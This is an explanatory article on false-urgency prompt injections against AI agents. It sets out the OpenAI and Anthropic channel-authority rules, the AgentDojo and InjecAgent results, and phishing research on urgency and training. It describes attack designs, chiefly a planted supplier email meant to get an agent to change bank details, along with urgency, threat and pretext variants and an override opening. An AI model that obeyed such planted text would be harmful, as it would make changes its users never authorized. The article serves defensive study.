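# Protecting AI agents from false urgency in prompt injections

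## What is a false-urgency prompt injection?

A false-urgency prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an AI agent will read it, falsely claiming that time is short to get the agent to act. The attacker can invent a deadline, an emergency or a last chance, and often adds that delay will cause a loss. Attackers borrow the technique from phishing, in which they send people messages that imitate a bank, an employer or a supplier to obtain money or passwords.

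An agent is a language model that can act through tools as well as write text. It can send email, browse the web, edit records or make payments, usually on behalf of a user and inside a product that a company, called the operator, has built on the model. An agent may take an action, such as paying an invoice, before anyone reads its output, whereas a person using an ordinary chatbot reads the answer and then decides what to do.

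A prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads to make it do something its user or operator did not ask for. The attacker can type the text as a user, which is a direct injection, or place it in untrusted content, which is an indirect injection. Untrusted content is text that comes from neither the user nor the operator, such as web pages, incoming email and tool outputs. Agents often encounter indirect injections because people use them to read material from strangers. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false claims, more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions.

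### How planted text reaches the model

Each time a chat model runs, it receives the conversation so far as a list of messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, gives every message a role that records its source: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the company that built the application, user for the person using it, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for a program's output. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to that tool. The program runs, its result is added to the conversation as a new tool message, and the model runs again on the longer list. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

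For example, a user might ask an office agent to summarize the morning's inbox. The agent calls its email tool, which adds eight messages to the conversation below the user's request. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains a request to change the bank details on file, but an attacker wrote it and owns the new account. The agent can make the change because the same user has it update supplier records on other days.

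*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections by how attackers build them. It represents the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the application's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is the data the agent has fetched. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as data. An indirect injection is a string x inside one segment of d, and the attacker looks for the x most likely to cause the unwanted action. In the office example, u is the request for a summary, d is the eight emails, and x is the supplier's message.

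Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Role labels help, but the model receives them as more text in the same sequence. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and a request to change a supplier's bank details can be worded the same way whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

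Where the injected text appears also affects whether an attack succeeds. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks succeeded more often in fields that can hold almost any text, such as the content of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. The paper says this is probably because an instruction blends in better where the surrounding format is loose. The body of an email has almost no fixed format.

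### Which channels carry authority

Developers respond to the problem by ranking the channels. OpenAI puts fixed rules that nobody can override first, followed by system, developer and user messages, then default guidelines. Below these is a level called "No Authority", which covers tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar division. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, operators and users. It should treat instructions inside "conversational inputs", such as tool results, documents and search results, only as information.

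Damianakis and Psounis summarize several vendors' documents in one table of authority tiers, in which tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents and uploaded files have no authority. They caution that the tiers are a summary, not a standard, and that vendors differ on details such as the rank of the model's earlier turns. They draw a rule from OpenAI's text that a lower channel must not by default override a higher one, "no matter how authoritatively it is phrased". The supplier's message therefore has no authority, even if it has capitals, a deadline, a director's signature and a convincing story.

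The agent should still read the message and report it. In a very similar case, where a user shares an email that contains instructions, Anthropic says Claude should not follow them directly but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. A good summary would mention that the supplier has asked for new bank details, and by what date, and the agent would leave the record unchanged. The right response is less clear when the user delegates, because OpenAI's rules let a higher-level instruction give authority to a tool's output. A user who tells the agent to deal with whatever suppliers ask for this morning may therefore give the supplier's request authority that it would not have if the user had asked only for a summary.

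All this describes how models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above developer messages, developer above user, and user above tool, but it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which attacks a model's safety training to obtain content that its developers trained it to refuse. An injection overrides the instructions of a user or an application, often to cause an ordinary action, such as updating a supplier's record without an authorized request.

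### The same request in five versions

An attacker can keep the supplier's name, the new account and the request the same and change only the wording around them. The table uses the scheme of Damianakis and Psounis, who classify each passage of an injection by the part of the message it alters.

| Version | What the attacker adds | What the addition alters | Class in Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
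| Bare request | Nothing | Nothing; the agent gets no reason to comply | Instruction manipulation (plain command) |
| Emphasis marker | Capitals, exclamation marks, a label of importance, or the request a second time | How far the request stands out from the rest of the inbox | Instruction manipulation (emphasis) |
| Urgency cue | A claim that the change has to precede this afternoon's payment run | The time that seems to remain for checking | Social engineering (urgency and threat) |
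| Threatened loss | A claim that a late change will stop the next delivery | The apparent cost of waiting | Social engineering (urgency and threat) |
| Pretext | A story about an audit that obliges the supplier to move its account | The apparent oddness of the request | Social engineering (pretext) |

The most important boundary here is between the second row and the third. Damianakis and Psounis classify marking an instruction as important as manipulation of the instruction itself, but they classify real-world time pressure as social engineering because it supplies a reason to comply. A practical test is whether the added words could be false. A colleague in accounts would know whether the payment run takes place this afternoon, but nobody could check a label of importance. The word "urgent" by itself is close to the boundary, since it refers to time but includes nothing to verify.

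This scheme treats deadlines, emergencies, scarcity and threats as sub-types of one technique. Damianakis and Psounis labelled their collection of public attacks only by technique, so their counts don't separate deadlines from threats. A sender can set a deadline without threatening a consequence, or the reverse, so an experiment has to vary the two separately to learn which one influences the agent.

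A pretext, in the broad sense that fits the study of fraud, is a false but plausible story that explains why someone is making a request. Damianakis and Psounis define the term more narrowly. They count a claimed purpose, such as an audit or a security test, as a pretext, but they call a bare false fact, such as the closure of the old account, a "false premise" and group it with arguments. Most attackers would use both in one paragraph.

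Attackers usually mix these elements, and they do not always need the deadline. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack email that outside security researchers reported to it. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a reorganisation, with a short to-do list, and claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The only deadline was for a harmless item on the list. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the agent to research the day's email about a new employee process. This result covers only one message and one user prompt, but it illustrates that a deadline may help an email look routine without being part of the attack itself.

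### Two standard test environments

Researchers measure such attacks mostly in simulated workplaces. Later tests follow two designs from 2024, both of which pair a task from the user with a separate goal for the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo around four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 cases for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. In total, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals produce 629 cases. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to another account.

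The agent in AgentDojo has to choose its own tools, and some tasks require a chain of up to 18 calls. While working, it encounters the injection in a place where an outsider could realistically have put it. Ordinary program code then inspects the environment to check, for example, whether the agent transferred money or sent an email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection strong enough to manipulate the agent might also manipulate the judge.

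InjecAgent is simpler. Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as a money transfer or an unlocked front door, and the other 32 are meant to steal private data. The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, supplies a ready-made result containing the injection, and records what the agent does next. In the data-theft cases, GPT-4 then simulates the stolen data, and the attack counts only if the agent sends that data to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's instruction fills the entire field an attacker can write to in the tool result, whereas a real attacker might hide it in an otherwise normal email, as in the bank-details case.

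Both benchmarks are still in use. Damianakis and Psounis list them among those that researchers commonly use to evaluate recent defences, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026) describes both as frameworks that separate the user's task from the attacker's objective. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses AgentDojo to study attacks, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to test a guard model that checks each action before a tool carries it out. The 2024 scores are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and they are now more dated than the benchmarks' designs.

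In their standard form, neither AgentDojo nor InjecAgent tests false urgency. AgentDojo's default attack is a message that poses as the user, labels itself important and tells the model to do the attacker's task before the original one. It sets an order of work but no deadline. Its success depends heavily on its wording. Against GPT-4o, a version that named neither user nor model succeeded in 45.8% of cases, and one that gave the wrong name for the user succeeded in 23.2%. InjecAgent's "enhanced" setting adds a fixed opening that marks the instruction as important and tells the model to disregard everything before it. With this opening, the success rate rose from 24% to 47% against one GPT-4 agent but fell from 11.4% to 3.4% against Claude 2. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the stock phrase alerted Claude 2 to the attack. These findings concern emphasis, impersonation and override, so they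 don't show the effect of a deadline.

### Attack success rate and utility under attack

Two numbers summarise most of these tests. The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, as the test defines it. Utility under attack is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes while injections are present.

Suppose a tester runs 200 variants of the inbox task, each with an injection in the mail. In 30 of them the agent changes the supplier's bank details, so the attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. In 150 it writes a correct summary and does nothing else, so utility under attack is 75%. In the other 20 it does neither, perhaps because it stops halfway. The agent may also have written a correct summary in some of the 30 successful attacks, but AgentDojo does not count those towards utility because the attack had side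 effects. If the agent writes 180 correct summaries (90%) when the inboxes are clean, the attacks have reduced utility by 15 percentage points. A filter that deleted every incoming email would reduce the attack success rate to zero but would also lower utility, so either figure is of little use without the other.

Tests define attack success differently. Zhan and colleagues calculate the success rate from valid outputs only. If an attack succeeded in 30 of 200 runs and 40 other runs produced garbled output, their method would give 30/160, or about 19%, instead of 15%. In one AgentDojo travel case, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the rate was 0%. A low rate can also reflect a model's lack of ability. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models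 tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injection.

To isolate the effect of a false deadline, the tester would rerun the same 200 cases with only the deadline added. If the agent changed the bank details in 48 of them, the attack success rate would be 24%, and the deadline would account for 9 percentage points of that. If the tester instead added a deadline, a label of importance and a story about an audit together, the rate could also be 24%, but the tester could not tell which addition had caused the rise.

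## Why does urgency work on people, and how large is its effect?

In some phishing experiments, urgent wording deceived more people, and in others it did no better, or did worse, than a friendly or routine message. The effect of urgency is hard to isolate because an urgent email usually differs from a calm one in other ways too, a problem that also arises in tests on AI agents. The story in the message, and how well it fits what the reader is doing, probably makes a larger difference, although the evidence for that also has weaknesses.

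### How urgency might influence a reader

Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms: quick judgement by rule of thumb, misdirected attention, fear of loss, and obedience to apparent authority.

*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes seven principles behind successful scams. One of them, the "time principle", is based on judgement by rule of thumb. It holds that people use a different decision strategy when they have to make an important choice quickly, and that hustlers steer them towards one that involves less reasoning. Stajano is a computer scientist, and Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC programme that replicated common scams on unsuspecting people.

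In one of the programme's scams, a woman posing as a wealthy customer phones a pub to say she has lost a diamond ring there, and offers £200 to whoever finds it. Her accomplice at the bar produces the ring and asks for a reward. The barman claims the reward is only £20, haggles, and pays £50 from the till because he expects to collect £200 from the owner. The ring cost £5, and she never calls back. The barman believes he must act quickly or lose the opportunity, so he does not stop to assess the situation.

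Stajano and Wilson base their explanation on research into decision-making. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Later experiments found that time pressure makes people rely even less on reasoned judgement and more on feeling. For example, people might assume that an email with the right logo is genuine. This rule of thumb is quick and usually correct, but an attacker can exploit it just by copying the logo. Stajano and Wilson initially left time pressure off their list because they were unsure whether it was a weakness in victims or just a technique scammers use. They added it after reading the decision research, and they acknowledge that their own evidence is qualitative because the televised scams were not controlled experiments.

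They link the time principle to scarcity: people tend to want something more when it seems to be running out. Scarcity is one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, which researchers have since tried on language models. Khadka, Ullah and colleagues (2024) list six such principles that phishing emails often use: scarcity, authority, liking, social proof (other people have already done it), consistency (with the reader's earlier behaviour) and reciprocity (returning a favour). Scarcity and urgency overlap but differ. "Only three places left" implies that time is short without setting a deadline, while a deadline for changing a password involves nothing scarce. Several phishing experiments tested scarcity, so their results apply only indirectly to deadlines.

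In the attention account, unlike the rule-of-thumb account, urgency may make the reader think more. *Why do people get phished?* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2011) studied people targeted by a real phishing attempt. It found that most processed the email superficially, but that urgency cues stimulated more processing, which could distract readers from signs of fraud. For example, a reader might worry about a closed account and never look at the sender's address. In *Research article phishing susceptibility* (Wang and colleagues, 2012), people who attended more to emotional triggers such as urgency were more likely to respond, while people who attended more to signs of deception, or put more effort into reading the email, were less likely to. *Individual processing of phishing emails* (Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath) also concluded, from a field experiment with 194 people, that attention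 and careful thought protect readers.

These findings do not show how large urgency's effect is. Vishwanath and colleagues' model explains nearly half of the variation in susceptibility, but it also includes people's media habits and how much email they receive. Wang and colleagues surveyed students once about a single attack. They did not vary the degree of urgency, and recommended that later studies do so. Students who had already replied to the threatening email may also have remembered the threat better than the address, so we cannot conclude from the survey that attention to the threat caused the reply.

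Fear of loss matters because people generally give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Someone warned that their account will close weighs a serious loss against the minor trouble of clicking a link. Adding "tonight" makes the loss seem closer and leaves less time to check whether the warning is real.

Attackers also use people's habit of obeying officials and managers, which Stajano and Wilson call the social compliance principle. In another televised scam, two fake police officers pretended to arrest a woman who had just taken a man's money for a car. They told the man to wait in the kitchen while they checked his story, then drove away with the car and his money. An email in a director's name depends on the same habit, and a deadline gives an employee a reason not to phone the director first. In *Exploring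 Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) rated nine simulated phishing emails that had gone to about 62,000 employees, and found that cues of authority made people more likely to click. The number of employees is large, but with only nine emails, one with an unusual story or wording could change the result.

### Experiments on urgent wording

The best evidence that urgency works on people comes from Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*. It pools results from 48 papers in which researchers sent phishing emails to people in their normal surroundings. Most of the papers came from a search in March 2019. On average, the emails deceived 21% of recipients.

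For experiments that compared two versions of an email, Sommestad and Karlzén calculated a relative risk, which is the share of people deceived by one version divided by the share deceived by the other. For established deceptive tactics, such as references to urgency or authority, the average was 2.6 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). If a plain email deceived 10 people out of 100, the same email with such a tactic would deceive about 26. This effect is substantial, but the estimate comes from eight comparisons in only two studies. It also combines urgency with other tactics, so the effect of a deadline alone is unknown.

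One reviewed experiment points the other way. A message that stressed scarcity and asked for swift action deceived 9.1% of people, while a familiar, humorous one deceived 10.3%. Because both messages tried to persuade, the similar rates suggest only that a friendly tone can be as effective as scarcity, not that scarcity had no effect.

*Predicting susceptibility to social influence in phishing emails* (Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues, 2019) compared more of Cialdini's principles in a role-play with 985 participants. Emails that used scarcity or social proof were the least successful, and emails that used consistency or reciprocity were the most successful. A questionnaire about what persuades the participants produced the same ranking. For most of the principles, people who were generally susceptible to a principle were also more likely to fall for emails that used it, so the average effect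 of scarcity can hide a minority whom it affects strongly. Role-play may also weaken scarcity in particular, because participants lose nothing by ignoring an offer.

A more recent workplace study found no effect of urgency. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 European companies during 2024. They wrote 31 templates and labelled each one for urgency, authority, apparent internal origin, personal details, and the emotions it was meant to provoke. They counted unsafe actions, such as clicking a link, downloading a file or submitting information. The failure rate, meaning the share of recipients who took an unsafe action, was 5.1% over the whole year.

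Urgency and authority had no meaningful relationship with failure. Appeals to altruism had the strongest correlation with failure (0.070), followed by apparent internal origin (0.060) and personal details (0.046). Even the strongest is weak, accounting for about half of one percent of the variation. Tóth and colleagues suggest that employees are so used to urgent messages that the messages have become less effective. All the employees received mandatory security training, so the result may not apply to people who have never had any.

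The rates for individual templates show how much else was changing at the same time.

| Lure | Urgent? | Apparently internal? | Groups that received it (of 30) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's mention of the reader in a project tracker | No | No | 2 | 36.0% |
| Update of personal information for HR | No | Yes | 23 | 10.8% |
| Quick approval or follow-up to a call | Yes | Yes | 20 | 10.6% |
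| Password reset | Yes | No | 18 | 6.2% |
| Action required on unused vacation days | Yes | Yes | 9 | 2.9% |
| Request for assistance | No | Yes | 13 | 0.8% |
| Alert about personal data on the dark web | Yes | No | 2 | 0.0% |

When templates are weighted by the number of groups that received them, the urgent and non-urgent ones both average about 5%. Rates vary much more within each category than between the two averages. The request for quick approval got 10.6% and the request for assistance got 0.8%, although both appeared to come from inside the company and appealed to the reader's helpfulness. That difference may not be due to urgency alone, because the quick approval email also provoked fear and told a different story. The HR update, which had no urgency, did slightly better than either.

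The null result has this weakness too. Every recipient of a given template saw the same wording, so a test of urgency across the study in effect compares 31 emails, not 13,000. If the urgent templates happened to have less convincing stories, the average could hide a real effect of urgency.

Weak reporting adds to the uncertainty, since 45 of the 82 phishing studies in one systematic review did not contain enough data to calculate an effect size. Researchers have also studied the recipients of phishing much more than the messages. Of the 140 statistical tests in the papers Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, 116 concerned characteristics of the recipient, such as age or personality, and only 16 concerned the message. The evidence suggests that urgency sometimes makes a phishing email more effective, possibly by a factor of two or more, but has no reliable effect across the varied emails that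 trained employees receive.

### Claimed urgency and real time pressure

A message can use urgent wording when the reader has plenty of time, and a reader can be short of time whatever the message says. Experiments on rushed readers measure the effect of really being short of time. They don't test whether an email can make someone feel that way, so they are not evidence that urgent wording works.

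*Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the clearest experiments on real time pressure. In it, 224 university students and staff judged 36 emails, half phishing and half legitimate, on a six-point scale. Some participants, chosen at random, were told they had five minutes for the whole task, or about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and usually took 10 to 15 minutes, or 17 to 25 seconds per email.

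The main measure was d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well a person tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of phishing emails the participant identified, the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate emails the participant wrongly called phishing, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means the participant did no better than guessing. The measure is useful because someone who calls every email phishing catches all the phishing emails but can't tell them from legitimate ones.

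Participants with the time limit scored 1.00 on average, and those without it scored 1.19. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, these scores correspond to judging about 69% and 72% of emails correctly. The limit accounted for about 3% of the variation between participants (η² = 0.03). The difference was statistically significant, but Jones and colleagues describe it as relatively small and note that a stricter limit might have a different effect. Yan and Gozu had earlier found a difference in the same direction: people who had to answer at first sight identified fewer fraudulent emails than people who took their time. Their experiment used only phishing emails, so it could not show whether the people who took their time judged emails better or were just more suspicious.

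Jones and colleagues also found some support for the rule-of-thumb account. Some participants took the cognitive reflection test, three short problems that each have an obvious but wrong answer. People who resisted the obvious answers were better at telling phishing from legitimate email, and their scores explained about 9% of the variation in d′, which is still modest. This result concerns a stable difference between people, whereas an attacker who invents a deadline is trying to change how one person thinks for a few minutes.

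The experiment probably overstates how careful people are in ordinary life. Every participant knew that some of the emails were fraudulent, and the most accurate entered a draw for a cash prize. An employee reading email between meetings has neither the warning nor the incentive. The five-minute limit may therefore have a larger or smaller effect in an office, and the experiment can't determine which.

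Mental load seems to matter too. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes research led by Milena Head at McMaster University, in which people became significantly worse at spotting suspicious messages while analysing data or switching rapidly between applications. People are also more likely to accept a fake software update when it interrupts a demanding memory task. However, Sommestad and Karlzén cite a study in which people with a high email load paid less attention to signs of fraud but were less likely to respond to a phishing email, presumably because they left many messages unanswered.

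An attacker can sometimes choose a moment when the reader is likely to be busy, but usually cannot control the reader's workload. A false deadline can have the effect that Jones and colleagues measured only if the reader believes it and hurries. Some readers will instead treat the deadline as a sign of fraud. This may be one reason why experiments with real time limits and experiments with urgent wording give different results. Both results can be true, because a rushed reader can make more mistakes even if urgent emails are no more effective than other emails on average.

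### Pretexts and the reader's own work

A pretext gives a reason for the request, and its detail may be part of why it works. The University at Buffalo's *Profitable phishing schemes slyly tinker with our heads, then rip us off* (2015) describes an experiment in which an information-rich phishing email deceived 68% of 125 undergraduates. Arun Vishwanath, who worked on the study, attributes this to "social presence", the sense of corresponding with a real person, which lowers distrust and leads people to evaluate a message less carefully. The email was also urgent and meant to frighten, so the 68% reflects both the deadline and the richer presentation.

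A detailed story still fails if it has nothing to do with the reader. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a test in which everyone received the same phishing email about a missed voice call. Recipients who had missed a call found the email more believable than those who knew they had not, and they focused on its compelling parts instead of the signs of deception. In another test, researchers emailed military cadets about their grades at the end of the semester and concluded that the timing was key.

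Differences in relevance may also explain some large gaps between lures. In one student experiment in the meta-analysis, an email about a credit card deceived 0.3% of recipients, while one about course registration deceived 37%. The registration email threatened students with the loss of something they valued, so both fear of loss and relevance could have contributed. The gap suggests that a threat works best when it concerns something the reader could lose.

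Sommestad and Karlzén tried to measure the overall importance of the story by comparing different scams that researchers had sent to the same population. The more successful scam deceived 5.9 times as many people as the less successful one, with a confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.9. This ratio can't be compared with the 2.6 for established tactics to show that the story matters more than urgency, because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which scam was "better" only after seeing the results, so the ratio could never fall below one. If two equally convincing emails each went to 50 people, and by chance one deceived four people and the other six, this method would give a relative risk of 1.5 in favour of the second story.

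Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 5.9, since the 39 comparisons averaged about 900 people each. The figure is good evidence that lures vary greatly in their effect, and researchers at UC San Diego Health later found a wide spread too. But the figure does not show which part of the content was responsible. The more effective lures may have had a closer fit, a stronger threat, a more familiar sender or some combination.

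Fitting an email to its target also takes more than adding the recipient's name. When Sommestad and Karlzén compared pairs of emails, the version adapted more closely to its target deceived about 1.5 times as many people. But across all the experiments, emails adapted to an individual, for example by greeting the person by name, deceived an average of 17% of people, the same as generic emails. The apparent sender can matter much more. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for an email that appeared to come from someone they knew, compared with 16% when it appeared to come from a stranger.

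The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the idea of fit into a rating system called the Phish Scale. Organisations use it to judge how difficult a simulated phishing email is to detect, so that they do not mistake an easy test for a well-trained workforce. An assessor first counts the cues that could reveal the fraud, such as spelling errors, a suspicious link or a generic greeting. The assessor then rates premise alignment, which is how closely the story matches the recipients' work and circumstances. Five elements each receive a score from 0 to 8, and the total is:

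premise alignment = process + relevance + events + consequences − warnings

"Process" measures how well the email imitates a workplace procedure, "relevance" measures how closely it relates to the recipients' jobs, and "events" measures how well it matches other things happening at the time. "Consequences" measures how much it makes readers worry about what will happen if they don't click. "Warnings" measures how much training or how many alerts recipients have already had about the same premise. A total of 18 or more counts as high alignment, and 10 or less as low.

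The supplier's request for new bank details is an example, with scores chosen for illustration. If it goes to an accounts clerk, it might score 8 for process, 8 for relevance, 2 for events and 2 for consequences, minus 6 because the company has warned staff about payment fraud. The total is 14, which is medium. If the attacker adds that a late change will stop the next delivery, the consequences score might rise to 6 and the total to 18, which is high. If the same threatening version goes to a graphic designer, it might score 4, 0, 2 and 6, minus 6, for a total of only 6, because the designer does not handle supplier accounts even though the threat is just as severe.

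Urgency can move an email's Phish Scale rating in either direction. A threatened consequence can raise premise alignment, which makes the email harder to detect. But the scale also counts time pressure and threatening language among the cues that can expose an email, and more cues make it easier to detect. A deadline therefore gives the reader a reason to act, but an alert reader may recognize it as a warning sign. The balance between these effects may differ between workplaces, which would be consistent with the mixed results on urgent wording.

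A large workplace test gave the scale some support. Click rates rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as the rated difficulty of the lure increased. But difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in behaviour (η² = 0.007), partly because most people did not click on any lure. The test used a rating that combines premise alignment with cue count, so it did not establish how much premise alignment contributes on its own.

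People may judge an email as a whole instead of checking it piece by piece, so counting cues may not match how they read. Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Forest or trees?*, examined which cues people used to identify phishing and found evidence of this "global processing". If so, the effect of a deadline depends on the message around it. An accounts clerk with a payment run this afternoon may find a supplier's deadline ordinary, while a clerk who completed the run yesterday has a good reason to call the supplier.

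## How well does phishing awareness training protect people?

Phishing awareness training, as most employers deliver it, makes people only slightly less likely to fall for a phishing email. In a randomised trial with nearly 20,000 hospital employees, training lowered the share who fell for an email by an average of 1.7 percentage points, while that share differed by as much as 29 points from one email to another. In another large trial, employees who saw a training page fell for phishing emails more often than those who did not. Most studies that report larger benefits had no untrained group for comparison, or measured knowledge instead of behaviour.

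Employers commonly use two kinds of training. Annual awareness training is a mandatory online course about security in general, usually with videos and quizzes. In embedded training, the employer sends a simulated phishing email without notice. Only employees who click the link see the lesson, a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. The method is based on the assumption that people learn best just after an error.

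### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on both kinds. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, and counted a click on the link as a failure. It had randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a page of tips or an interactive exercise, in either a generic version or a "contextual" version built around the email they had clicked.

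The trial used ten lures, each with its own story and wording. Within each group, random subgroups received them in different orders. A very convincing email in one month therefore affected trained and untrained people alike, and could not make the training look worse than it was.

Annual training had no visible effect. Employees took the course on different dates, so in any month some had just finished it and others had last taken it more than a year before. Ho and colleagues found no significant relation between the time since the course and the chance of failing (odds ratio 0.998 for each additional 30 days, 95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). Because everyone had to take the course, this comparison would not have detected a benefit that lasted all year without fading.

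Embedded training had a small effect. Ho and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 9.5% lower in the trained groups, after adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. Averaged over the ten lures, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. An attacker may need only one click, and in a company of 1,000 people the training would prevent about 17 clicks on a typical email and leave about 120.

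The trial also gives rough evidence on whether teaching people about urgency helps. Both contextual pages listed threats and urgent language among five warning signs, while the generic tips page covered spelling, odd tone and suspicious links. One lure was a speeding ticket with a fine that would rise if the reader did not pay. It deceived 20.4% of the control group, 20.1% of people assigned the generic tips and 16.4% of those assigned the contextual tips. However, it deceived a larger share of people assigned the contextual exercise (19.4%) than of those assigned the generic exercise (17.3%), so the lesson on urgency gave no consistent advantage.

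### Which lures deceived the most people

The lures differed far more than the training groups did.

| Lure | Pressure on the reader | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | A suspended account | 1.8% |
| Stolen password | Loss of access without a password reset | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment | An approaching enrolment period | 7.6% |
| Shared document | None | 9.0% |
| Medical document | A request for review as soon as possible | 9.2% |
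| DocuSign document | None | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation plan | A required signature | 10.3% |
| Speeding ticket | A fine that rises if unpaid | 18.6% |
| Dress code | Discipline for future violations | 27.7% |
| Vacation and sick leave policy | None | 30.8% |

The most successful phishing emails were not consistently more urgent than the least successful ones. The most successful email announced a new vacation policy, while one that threatened to cut off the reader's access deceived almost nobody. But the second and third most successful emails both threatened a consequence. The two emails about documents on OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, come closest to a controlled comparison. One asked for a prompt review and the other did not, and their failure rates were almost equal. This is only weak evidence that the request for speed added little, because the emails also had different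 kinds of sender.

Relevance probably explains more, because vacation and dress rules apply to every employee and human resources departments do send such notices. A warning about a compromised account is a standard phishing lure that many employees have learned to distrust. But the benefits email also appeared to come from human resources and concerned most of the staff, and it deceived only 7.6%. Ho and colleagues did not test what made a lure effective, and ten emails are too few to answer that question.

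Christian Dameff and Ariana Mirian, who both worked on the trial, drew a lesson from these differences in their conference talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025): "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" An employer could halve its failure rate just by sending simulated phishing emails that are easier to spot, without teaching employees anything.

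### Other workplace trials

An earlier randomised trial, reported in *Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014), found no significant benefit from embedded training. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over about seven months to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. Every email encouraged immediate action, and the training page listed this as one of five warning signs. People in the control group who clicked were told that they had fallen for a phishing email but received no lesson, so the trial measured what the lesson added to that notice.

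Among the people who clicked on the first email, 34% of those who had been sent to the lesson clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those who had seen only the notice. The control group had just 173 people, too few to detect a difference of one or two percentage points. The result rules out a large benefit but is compatible with the small one found at UC San Diego Health.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the most discouraging trial, in which a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as submitting a password. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions (roughly 4.6% of the emails sent to them), compared with 2,155 (roughly 3.7%) in the half who saw no training page. Short warnings above the suspicious emails, which the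 company tested at the same time, did reduce dangerous actions substantially.

A false sense of security may explain why the training page made people more careless. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. Employees could also choose whether to read the page, and the trial did not test mandatory lessons.

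In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) then tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They studied 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company, who received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. One group saw a training page after submitting a password. Another got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to mandatory training. A control group got no feedback.

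The training page and the warning both reduced repeat failures. Among people who failed at least once, about 10 of 127 in the control group submitted a password on all three emails, compared with 1 of 151 who saw the training page and 2 of 136 who got the warning. The warning was as effective as the training page at preventing password submissions, and more effective at preventing clicks. Mandatory training after a second failure brought no measurable improvement, and a box of chocolates for reporting phishing had no effect either.

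Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. This fits their interviews with 25 employees, in which people who had failed repeatedly could list the usual warning signs but said they had been too busy to look for them. But the warning email also threatened a consequence and involved the manager, and the experiment never tested a friendly reminder alone. The counts of people who failed three times are also very small.

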